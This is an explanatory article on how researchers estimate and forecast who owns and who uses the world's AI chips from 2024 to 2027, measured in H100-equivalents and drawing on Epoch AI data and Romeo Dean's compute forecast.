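# Forecasting who uses the world's AI compute, 2024 to 2027

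## What is being divided, and what is the difference between owning and using it?

AI compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence. It comes from AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which carry out huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. A few large technology companies own most of these chips. The frontier labs, which develop the most capable AI models, mostly do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) depend mainly on their parent companies' chips. Because the owners of the world's AI chips are quite different from the users, researchers have to estimate ownership and use separately.

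An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the model's outputs. Inference means running the finished model, which combines a user's input with those numbers to produce an answer. Both consist of multiplications and additions, too many for ordinary processors to finish in a useful time. Manufacturers rate the speed of AI chips in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where each operation is one multiplication or addition. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 at about $34,000, has a theoretical maximum of almost two quadrillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks who buys, owns and uses AI chips, writes in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of them.

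A lab divides its chips between research experiments, training and inference, so its compute limits how much of each it can do. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025, down from more than half in 2024, and the rest to serve around a billion users. Epoch AI also estimates that a lab with the equivalent of a million H100s could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at once. A lab with half its rival's compute has to run fewer experiments, train smaller models or serve fewer people. Better methods can make up some of the difference, so the lab with the most compute does not necessarily have the best model.

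A lab's share of compute matters as well as the amount, because chips are scarce. Leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can buy, so when one lab gets more, others get fewer. The share also limits how long a lab can outgrow everyone else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's total about tripled. At those rates, a lab that starts the year with 10% of the total ends it with about 13%, but a lab that starts with 80% would need more compute than exists.

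### The H100-equivalent

Counting chips one by one would be misleading, since a new chip can do the work of several old ones. Researchers instead convert every chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e, by comparing its peak speed with that of the H100:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers, and using fewer bits makes each number less precise but the arithmetic faster. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI (2026) counts a million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists Nvidia's newer GB200 as 2.53 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 1,299 trillion operations per second, is equivalent to about 0.66 H100e. Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed for older chips that have no 8-bit mode.

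The other main source to use the unit is *Compute Forecast* (Romeo Dean, 2025), the compute supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean's definition is based on Total Processing Performance, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The H100 scores about 15,800, which is 8 × 1,979 rounded, so the two definitions should give nearly the same answer for most chips. Dean counts only chips that score at least 4,000, just below the score of Nvidia's best chip of 2021.

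All of this rests on one line of the specification sheet, and the most important thing it leaves out is memory. To produce each new word or word fragment, a chip has to read the model's numbers out of its memory, and when it serves few users at a time the reading takes longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same 8-bit speed, so each counts as exactly one H100e. But *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a reference page from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the H100, readable at 3.35 terabytes per second, and 141 gigabytes at 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200. Take a model whose numbers fill 70 gigabytes. The H100 can read it through about 48 times a second and the H200 about 69 times, so for a single user the H200 can write over 40% faster. (With many users at once, one reading can serve all of them, and arithmetic counts for more again.)

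The unit also does not count gains below 8 bits, where a growing part of AI work now happens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* lists a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips at 1,080 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and a rack of GB200s at 720 quadrillion, but each chip of either type counts as 2.53 H100e.

The choice of measure matters a lot for growth rates. Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) set out an index for Epoch AI that includes memory and the communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) applied the index to chip sales and found that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. No single conversion rate would fix the problem, because different uses of a model need different proportions of arithmetic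 and memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) makes this point about AI agents. Dean treats H100e as most relevant to training and a strong proxy for inference, but uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many copies of a model a lab could run.

The error affects shares less, because it would cancel out of the division if every lab had the same mix of chips. But the mixes differ. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet was overwhelmingly Nvidia, while Epoch AI thinks Trainium2 accounted for about half the power draw of Anthropic's. Comparing those two labs in H100e is a better guide to how much training they can do than to how many users they can serve.

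### Stock and additions, sold and running

The stock is all the compute that exists on a given date, while additions are what the world gains over a quarter or a year. The two are easy to confuse because, when chip sales are growing fast, one year's additions can exceed the entire previous stock.

Suppose the world has 20 chips in January and adds 30 during the year. A lab that had one chip in January rents nine of the new ones. It has taken 30% of the additions, but its share of the stock in December is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Usage shares here are shares of the stock unless the text says otherwise. Growth rates can also describe either additions or the stock. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, 2026) reports that the compute of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That figure measures growth in additions,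 not in the world total.

The sold total can also include chips that aren't running yet. Chip makers book a sale on delivery, sometimes to a company that only assembles servers, and Epoch AI notes that installation can then take weeks or months. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e in operation, or 8.7% of the roughly 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold by then. If chips take one quarter to install, OpenAI's share of the compute that was running was 10.9%, and if they take two quarters, it was 14.5%. The 8.7% figure is wrong for a usage share because it divides running chips by sold chips.

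Epoch AI counts a chip as "used" when it is available to a lab, even if it sits idle for part of the day. A busy chip also runs well below its rated speed because it spends time waiting for data; Dean assumes that labs get 40% of the peak. A usage share is therefore a share of capacity rather than of work done. If all labs wasted the same fraction of their capacity, each lab's share of the work would equal its share of capacity. But a lab that keeps its chips busier than its rivals gets more work out of the same share, and Epoch AI does not try to model that.

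### Owner, user and customer

Suppose a cloud company owns 100 AI chips. It rents 60 to an AI lab and keeps 40 for its own business. The lab trains its next model on 45 of its 60 chips and runs its current model on the other 15. A bank has built its customer service assistant on the current model, and the assistant uses all 15 of those chips.

The cloud company can truthfully tell its investors that it has 100 AI chips. The lab can say that it has 60, and the bank can say that 15 chips power its assistant. Adding these figures gives 175 chips, although only 100 exist.

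| | By owner | By user | Careless count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Lab | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Bank | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 175 |

The careless count credits the 15 chips behind the bank's assistant to all three organisations, and the 45 training chips to two. Counting either by owner or by user, and assigning each chip to exactly one organisation, avoids this. The owner is whoever holds title to the chip. The user is the organisation whose research, training or model serving runs on it.

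The bank gets nothing in either column because it is a customer buying answers. The lab decides which chips produce those answers and could move the chips to research. If the bank had instead rented 15 chips from the cloud company and run a freely downloadable model on them, the bank would be their user, and the lab would have no claim to them. Third-party inference, where a cloud company runs a lab's model for its own customers, is harder to classify because the lab may earn money from chips it does not control.

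Both main sets of estimates separate owners from users. Epoch AI publishes one collection of figures on owners and another on users, and the one on owners credits rented compute to the cloud company that provides it. Dean lists owners and users separately, naming Microsoft only as an owner and OpenAI only as a user.

Real arrangements are more complicated than the invented one, because some companies both rent compute and rent it out. Microsoft rents some compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again to its own customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and has also signed a deal to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026. This makes it easy to count rented chips twice.

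### The basic identity

A user's share of the world's compute follows from a short piece of bookkeeping:

usage share = (compute owned and kept + compute rented in) ÷ world compute

"Kept" compute is compute the organisation owns and has not rented out. In the example, the cloud company owns 100 chips and keeps 40, so its share is 40%. The lab owns none and rents 60, so its share is 60%, and the bank's is 0%.

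These shares always add up to 100%. An organisation's usage is O − L + R, where O is the compute it owns, L is what it rents out and R is what it rents in. Every rental appears in one organisation's L and another's R, so rentals cancel when usage is summed over all organisations. That leaves the total of O, which is the world's compute. If a set of estimates adds up to more than 100%, some chips have been counted twice. The formula also works when compute is rented more than once. If a small cloud company owns 10 chips and rents them to a large one, which rents them to a lab, the small company's usage is 10 − 10 = 0, the large one's is 0 − 10 + 10 = 0, and the lab's is 10.

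For OpenAI and Anthropic, the "owned and kept" term is close to zero, so nearly all the work is in estimating what they rent. For a lab inside a larger company, the term has to mean only the chips that the parent company gives the lab. Google DeepMind, for example, does not get the chips that Google rents to outsiders or uses to rank advertisements.

Both terms apply to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the lab had about 892,000 H100e from Meta's own fleet and 91,000 from cloud companies. These add up to 983,000, but Epoch AI's central estimate for the lab is 996,000, because it simulates the total many times with different assumptions and takes the median, and the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians. The lab's usage share is therefore 6% of the about 16 million H100e running worldwide. The 90% range is 606,000 to 1.64 million H100e,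 or 4% to 10% of the worldwide total. It is this wide mostly because Meta does not publish how it divides its chips between the lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users.

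## How much AI compute is there, and how fast is it growing?

Calculating usage shares requires a world total, but nobody publishes a full count of AI chips. Researchers can estimate the total by dividing chip makers' revenue by the average price of a chip, which gives the number sold so far. Or they can work out how many chips factories are able to make, which also lets them forecast. Using the revenue method, Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Growth since then implies about 33 million by the middle of 2026.

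### Dividing revenue by price

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing hardware every quarter, but rarely how many chips it has sold. To estimate that number, Epoch AI subtracts 1–4% of the revenue for software and cloud services, splits the rest between chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated price.

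For example, Nvidia took in about $11 billion from its new Blackwell chips in the quarter that ended in January 2025. At an average of $37,000 each, that is almost 300,000 chips. Each counts as 2.53 H100e, so Blackwell sales added about 750,000 H100e to the world total in that quarter. The weakest part of this estimate is the price, which Epoch AI puts between $33,000 and $42,000, so the number of chips could be anywhere from 260,000 to 330,000.

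Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that the company shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The two errors partly cancel, so the model's total in H100 equivalents is about 7% below the total from Huang's figures.

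Other chip makers disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom and divides that by a price per chip, calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. AMD doesn't report its AI chips separately from its other data centre products. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, whose estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis).

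The figures for Amazon have been the least reliable. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) inferred a total of 2–3 million Trainium2 chips, mainly from the size of two data centre campuses Amazon built for Anthropic. Amazon later disclosed that it had deployed only 1.4 million by early 2026, and Epoch AI now relies mainly on that disclosure. The earlier central estimate of 2.5 million was higher than Amazon's figure by about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the world total.

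Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database that collects these estimates, gives most entries a 90% range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. It leaves out smaller chip designers, which lowers the total, and still counts chips that owners have retired, which raises it. Retirements can't have much effect yet, because the January 2026 version of the data has only about 1.6 million H100e sold in 2022 and 2023 combined. Scrapping all of those chips would reduce the total at the end of 2025 by only 8%.

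### Working from production limits

An AI chip needs three things that only a few companies can supply. The logic die does the arithmetic, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced ones. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, is a stack of memory chips that feeds data to the logic die. Advanced packaging joins the logic and memory with very dense wiring, and TSMC does most of that too. Whichever of the three is scarcest limits how many AI chips the world can make.

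Dean used these limits in April 2025 to forecast compute through 2027, by multiplying two annual growth factors:

growth in compute = growth in chip efficiency × growth in chip production = 1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.25

Efficiency here means computing power per unit of chip area. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to be the standard in 2027 and to be six times as fast as the H100 with about 2.4 times the area. That would make it 2.5 times as efficient, equivalent to growth of 1.35-fold a year for three years.

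Production means the total area of AI chips made. Dean expected packaging and memory factories to double their raw capacity every year, although TSMC had announced growth of only 1.6-fold a year in packaging. He then divided by 1.2 because each new generation is harder to make, which gives production growth of roughly 1.65-fold a year. He left wafers out of the calculation because AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced wafer production in 2023. He thought wafers would limit production only after 2027, and would then slow its growth to about 1.25-fold a year.

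| Dean's forecast | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per unit of chip area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area produced (in H100-sized chips) | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Compute produced in the year (H100e) | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Stock at the end of the year (H100e) | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |

The third row is the product of the first two, with some rounding. The stock is a little lower than addition would give (8.5 million plus 11 million is 19.5 million, not 18 million), so the figures are best treated as round numbers. The 2027 column depends partly on the AI 2027 scenario. Dean's efficiency trend would reach about 2.2 that year, but he raised it to 2.4 because he expected AI companies to automate the design of specialised inference chips. Without that assumption, 2027 production would be 55 million H100e instead of 60 million.

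Later evidence supports Dean's choice of bottlenecks. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. AI chip designers can get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers, but they had few other buyers to outbid for packaging or memory. TSMC's packaging capacity also grew about as fast as Dean assumed, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later.

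According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory took over during 2025 as TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. All three memory makers were effectively sold out by May 2026, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. The supply of advanced logic chips may tighten next, because Nvidia's Rubin needs TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process.

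Production limits are better for forecasting growth than for measuring the present total. Estimating the total from wafer production requires knowing how many dies fit on each wafer, how many are defective, and how much of the output goes to AI. Dean instead took his starting level from estimated shipments (1.2 million H100e from Nvidia in 2023, about 60% of the market), so his method partly depends on sales data. His figure of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025 still came close to Epoch AI's later figure of 20 million.

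### Why the published growth rates differ

Additions to AI compute have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year. Epoch AI also reports growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which seems to conflict with both figures.

The 3.3-fold figure, like the 2.5-fold figure, is a growth rate for additions, because Epoch AI calculated it by fitting a trend to the compute sold each quarter. Epoch AI introduces it as growth in "total available computing capacity", which makes it look like a growth rate for the stock. The 3.3-fold figure is higher mainly because its trend starts in 2022 rather than 2024, and so includes 2023, when additions grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT.

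The stock follows its own path. Its growth over a year is

growth in stock = 1 + (additions during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

After a surge in sales, additions are large compared with the old stock, so for a while the stock grows faster than additions do. If additions then settle at 2.5-fold growth, growth in the stock falls towards 2.5-fold as well. Adding up the quarterly sales in the January 2026 data, and using Epoch AI's later total of 20 million for the end of 2025, shows this happening:

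| | Added in the year (H100e) | Stock at year-end (H100e) | Growth in additions | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3M | 1.6M | – | – |
| 2024 | 5.3M | 6.9M | 4.1× | 4.4× |
| 2025 | 13.1M | 20M | 2.5× | 2.9× |
| 2026, if additions grow 2.5× again | 33M | 53M | 2.5× | 2.6× |

The 2024 jump is exaggerated because the data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only that year. Additions from Nvidia and Google alone grew 3.1-fold that year. Epoch AI's own figures for 2025 are slightly different, with the stock tripling and additions growing 2.7-fold.

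The row for 2026 is an extrapolation, but there is some evidence for the first half of the year. According to Epoch AI's data, about 12.6 million H100e had been sold by mid-2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold over the following year. Multiplying the two gives about 33 million H100e by mid-2026. As a check, sales in the first half of 2025 were 5.8 million, and if sales in the first half of 2026 were 2.5 times as high, the total would be about 34 million. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs grew at a similar rate, from about 0.8 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025 to 2 million a year later. The sales data were last updated on 24 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

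Growth may be slowing further. Epoch AI sees some sign of this since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from Rubin, its next generation of chips, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

The 4.6-fold figure measures growth in the number of agents the chips could serve, while the 2.6-fold figure measures growth in H100e for the same chips. Dividing the first by the second shows that an average H100e in mid-2026 could serve about 1.8 times as many agents as one a year earlier. The newest systems have advantages that H100e doesn't measure, such as fast links that let 72 chips work as one. Nvidia reports that its GB300 systems can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 on one large Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The improvement in H100e per megawatt is only about 1.7-fold.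 Nvidia's number is a best case from the company that sells the chips, but even a much smaller gain would make agent capacity grow faster than H100e.

### From sold to running

It takes months to turn a silicon wafer into a working part of a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Once the chip has shipped, a server maker may still have to build it into a server, which a cloud company then has to install, connect and test. This last stage, when the chip counts as sold but nobody can use it yet, is called the deployment lag.

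There is little evidence on how long this lag lasts. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months from delivery to first revenue. By late 2025 it said this took "within weeks". Neither figure includes the time chips spent with a server maker. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of about one quarter.

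Technical problems can also delay a whole generation of chips. In early 2025, many cloud companies had received Nvidia's GB200 racks but reportedly couldn't use them for months because they overheated. The gap between sold and running compute was therefore unusually wide in the first half of that year. The gap can't keep widening for long, because customers eventually stop buying chips they can't install.

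Epoch AI applies the lag by using the sales total from an earlier date. With a one-quarter lag, the chips running at the end of 2025 are those that chip makers had sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. With a two-quarter lag, they are those sold by the end of June, about 12 million. The one-quarter lag removes 20% of the end-2025 total because so many of the chips are new. In a market growing 10% a year, it would remove about 2%. With the same one-quarter lag, about 26 million of the 33 million H100e sold by mid-2026 would be running at that point.

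Assuming the same lag for all chips can be misleading. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage and customers install the rest immediately. With the sales figures above, 11.3 million H100e would be running at the end of 2025. This is the sum of two-thirds of the 6.9 million sold by the end of 2024 and one-third of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Applying the typical lag of one year to every chip would give only 6.9 million.

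OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e is either 10.9% or 14.5% of the running total, depending on the lag. Part of that difference comes from changing the lag for the total but not for OpenAI. The lag also affects the estimate for OpenAI, which Epoch AI derives from the power capacity that the lab disclosed. If chips take longer to install, fewer of OpenAI's were new Blackwells at the end of 2025, so the same power capacity means less compute. Epoch AI reports that uncertainty about the lag moves OpenAI's compute per megawatt between 0.83 and 1.16 times its central value. If the low end corresponds to a two-quarter lag, OpenAI had about 1.44 million H100e out of 12 million, or 12%. If the high end corresponds to a lag of half a quarter, it had about 2 million out of 18 million, or 11%. OpenAI's share was therefore probably 11–12% for any plausible lag, though its power capacity is also uncertain.

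This doesn't work for SpaceXAI, whose estimated 635,000 H100e comes mostly from counts of chips at known sites. A longer lag shrinks the world total but barely changes the lab's own figure, so its share rises from 4.0% with a one-quarter lag to 5.3% with a two-quarter lag.

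## Who owns the chips?

Epoch AI estimates that five US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Few companies publish counts of their chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold and then works out who bought them. Google and Amazon kept the chips they designed, at least until the end of 2025, so most of the work is in dividing Nvidia's sales among its buyers.

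### Splitting Nvidia's sales

Nvidia doesn't disclose how much each customer buys, but in most quarters it reports the share of its data centre revenue that comes from its largest customers, which has usually been about half. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that this share includes chips those customers buy through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Direct purchases alone could hardly reach half, because so much of Nvidia's hardware goes to server makers first.

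Epoch AI uses two outside estimates to divide this half among the hyperscalers. Bloomberg analysts estimated, using data up to January 2025, that Microsoft provided 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5% and Google's parent company, Alphabet, 5.6%. In late 2024, the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft had bought 485,000 Hopper chips that year, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

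Omdia's figure for Nvidia's total sales is much lower than Epoch AI's, perhaps because it covers only part of the year. Epoch AI therefore uses only the proportions in Omdia's data, and assumes that the five companies together provided 45% of Nvidia's revenue. Microsoft bought 485,000 of the five companies' 1,199,000 chips, so its share of Nvidia's revenue is 45% × 485,000 ÷ 1,199,000, or about 18%. Meta's is 8.4%. Both are within about a percentage point of Bloomberg's estimates.

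Epoch AI then averages the two sets and rounds the results. The averages are still shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes sales of graphics cards to gamers. Data centres provided about 88% of the total in 2024, so dividing by 0.88 gives shares of data centre revenue. For example, Meta's 9.5% becomes 11%.

### Why Meta's share rose from 11% to 13%

The analysts' estimates stop in January 2025, so they miss a year in which Epoch AI thinks Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute as in 2024. To update the shares, Epoch AI looks at capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on buildings and equipment. Microsoft and Meta get most of their AI compute from Nvidia, so their spending on Nvidia's chips should roughly follow their capex. In 2025, Microsoft's capex was about $110 billion and Meta's was $72 billion. If Microsoft still provided 21% of Nvidia's data centre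 revenue, the ratio of their capex would put Meta's share at 21% × 72 ÷ 110, or almost 14%.

The trend in Meta's capex also suggests that its share of Nvidia's data centre revenue increased. That revenue was about $194 billion in the year to January 2026. An 11% share would be $21 billion, or 30% of Meta's capex, a smaller fraction than in 2024. Epoch AI found this implausible because AI was presumably driving the growth in Meta's capex. It settled on a share of about 13%, which would be 35% of Meta's capex.

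The case for 13% isn't strong. When Epoch AI estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capex, it got 11% again for Meta, and 18% for Microsoft. Epoch AI's figures for Oracle imply that one percentage point of Nvidia's sales in the first three quarters of 2025 was about 67,000 H100e. The difference between 11% and 13% is therefore about 135,000 H100e, less than 1% of the world's compute.

Oracle's share is harder to estimate because Omdia is the only analyst firm with a figure for it. Oracle's capex was about half of Meta's, which suggests it accounted for 6–7% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. But Oracle leases its data centres and spends the "vast majority" of its capex on equipment, so Epoch AI raises the estimate to 7–8%. That would be just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. About half of those would have gone to Oracle's largest project, the data centre in Abilene,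 Texas, that serves OpenAI. Epoch AI considers that plausible, since Oracle has other large customers.

The shares also have to add up to what Nvidia discloses, but Nvidia hasn't always described the same group of customers. Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" to mean Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" to mean those four plus Meta. It leaves Meta out of the first group because Meta had no cloud business.

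For most of 2025, Nvidia said that large cloud providers made up about 50% of its data centre revenue. The 2024 shares for Microsoft, Amazon and Google total only 37%, or 42% with Oracle's roughly 5%. Raising Meta's share can't close this gap, and Oracle's increase closes only part of it. Epoch AI therefore raised Amazon's and Google's shares too, partly because the news site The Information had reported that each had ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell systems.

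| Share of Nvidia's data centre revenue | 2024 | Most of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% |
| Four cloud providers, without Meta | 42% | 46–47% |
| All five hyperscalers | 53% | 59–60% |

The cloud providers' 2025 total is still slightly below Nvidia's 50%. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia said that hyperscalers made up "slightly over 50%", and its finance chief said this meant the top five. Unlike the earlier figure, this one includes Meta. Epoch AI reduced all five shares for that quarter to add up to 53%. If it reduced them proportionally, Meta's share fell from 13% to a little under 12%.

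The last step is to convert revenue into chips. Hyperscalers pay perhaps 5–10% less per chip than smaller cloud companies, so they get more chips for the same money. If d is the discount and h is the hyperscalers' share of the market, the number of chips a hyperscaler gets per dollar, relative to the average customer, is

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

The fraction divides the average price by the hyperscaler's price, both relative to the full price. With h at 50%, the result is 1.03 to 1.06, so Meta's 13% of revenue would buy about 13.5% of the chips. Epoch AI applies these shares only to Nvidia's standard chips, because US hyperscalers have no use for the slower versions made for China.

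### Other owners and other chips

Epoch AI estimates SpaceX's holdings from the capacity of the two Colossus data centres in and around Memphis, which had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The estimate leaves out chips that SpaceX had bought but not yet installed, except for one batch.

CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI), has disclosed more. It had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. To convert the added power into chips, Epoch AI assumes about 1.5 kilowatts for each Hopper and 2.1–2.3 kilowatts for each Blackwell, including the rest of the server and networking equipment. It estimates that CoreWeave has 781,000 H100e in operation, or 852,000 including chips waiting for installation. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that renting out that many GPUs at $2–3 an hour should have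 earned CoreWeave $4.9 billion. Its actual revenue in 2025 was $5.1 billion.

The main evidence for AMD is another Omdia estimate that Meta bought about half of AMD's MI300X chips in 2024, Microsoft 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI assumes similar shares for 2025, but with a range of 30–60% for Meta.

Epoch AI assigns all of Google's TPUs to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips to Amazon, because each company designs them for its own use. Any error in the sales estimate therefore becomes an equal error in the owner's total. When Epoch AI cut its Trainium2 count by 0.7 million H100e in March 2026, its estimate of Amazon's holdings fell by the same amount. Epoch AI assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. Meta and Microsoft also design AI chips, but Epoch AI leaves those chips out because the numbers are small.

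Whatever remains after all these deductions goes into a category called "Other".

### The results and how they changed

Google owns the most AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it had around 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of that came from TPUs (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Google probably bought fewer Nvidia chips than Microsoft or Meta, so it wouldn't be first without the TPUs. The other four hyperscalers get most of their compute from Nvidia. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world's compute, not counting smuggled chips.

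The five hyperscalers own about 60% of Nvidia's compute but 71% of all compute, mainly because Epoch AI assigns them every TPU and Trainium.

Two companies' uncertainty ranges for Nvidia compute can overlap even when Epoch AI is fairly sure which company has more. Part of each range comes from uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and if Nvidia sold more than expected, both companies probably have more. Epoch AI's *FAQ* therefore warns against concluding from overlapping ranges that the order could be reversed.

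In an earlier post about the ownership data, Epoch AI put the hyperscalers' share lower, at about two-thirds, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. The figure was probably lower mainly because some chips were counted twice. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the calculation of "Other" did not properly subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips, which added about 1 million H100e to the total. The hyperscalers held about 14.2 million H100e, which is 71% of the correct total of 20 million but 68% of the uncorrected 21 million. Epoch AI fixed the error on 15 April. Two weeks later it added an estimate of smuggled chips, but this shouldn't change the hyperscalers' share, because Epoch AI assumes that those chips had been sold to smaller buyers.

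### What Nvidia's 2026 figures add

Epoch AI's ownership estimates end in December 2025. The best evidence since then comes from Nvidia, which in May 2026 began reporting revenue from a group it calls Hyperscale and has also published figures for earlier quarters. Nvidia (2026) defines the group as the public clouds and "the world's largest consumer internet companies", so it may include more companies than Epoch AI's five. In August, Nvidia revised the whole series after moving one unnamed company into Hyperscale because of "a change in their business model".

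| Quarter ending | What Nvidia said at the time | Hyperscale share, May version | Hyperscale share, August version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud providers, about 45% | 40% | 51% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud providers, about 50% | 54% | 56% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud providers, just under 50% | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud providers, about 50% | 58% | 59% |
| January 2026 | Top five, slightly over 50% | 54% | 68% |
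| April 2026 | – | 50% | 57% |
| July 2026 | – | – | 55% |

The May version is the better check on Epoch AI's estimates. It puts the hyperscalers' share at 54% for the quarter to January 2026, very close to the 53% Epoch AI had assumed. For the full year to January 2026 it puts their share at 55%, while Epoch AI's shares average about 57%, so Epoch AI may have assigned the hyperscalers slightly too many Nvidia chips. Two of the older quarters don't fit at all. In April 2025, Hyperscale had a smaller share than the cloud providers alone were supposed to have, even though Hyperscale should also include Meta. Either Epoch AI has misread one of the labels, or Nvidia has changed which companies it counts.

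Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, thinks the company that Nvidia moved is SpaceX, Benzinga (2026) reported. SpaceX now rents out compute to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI, a change in its business that would fit his view. Nvidia has not confirmed the name.

If Munster is right, SpaceX owned much more compute than Epoch AI estimates. The revision moved about $18 billion of revenue into Hyperscale for the year to January 2026. Blackwell systems typically cost less than $50,000 per GPU with networking, so that money could buy at least 360,000 GPUs, or about 900,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips installed in earlier years. Many of the chips could have been waiting for installation, in which case Epoch AI would have put them in "Other". Munster's numbers also don't quite match the revision. He estimates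 that SpaceX accounted for about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026, but the revision moved 6%.

Both versions show the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's revenue falling in early 2026. In the quarter to October, the latest with figures, hyperscale provided $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data centre revenue, or 56%, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The share was also 56% over the first nine months of Nvidia's financial year, compared with 64% in the previous year on the same definition.

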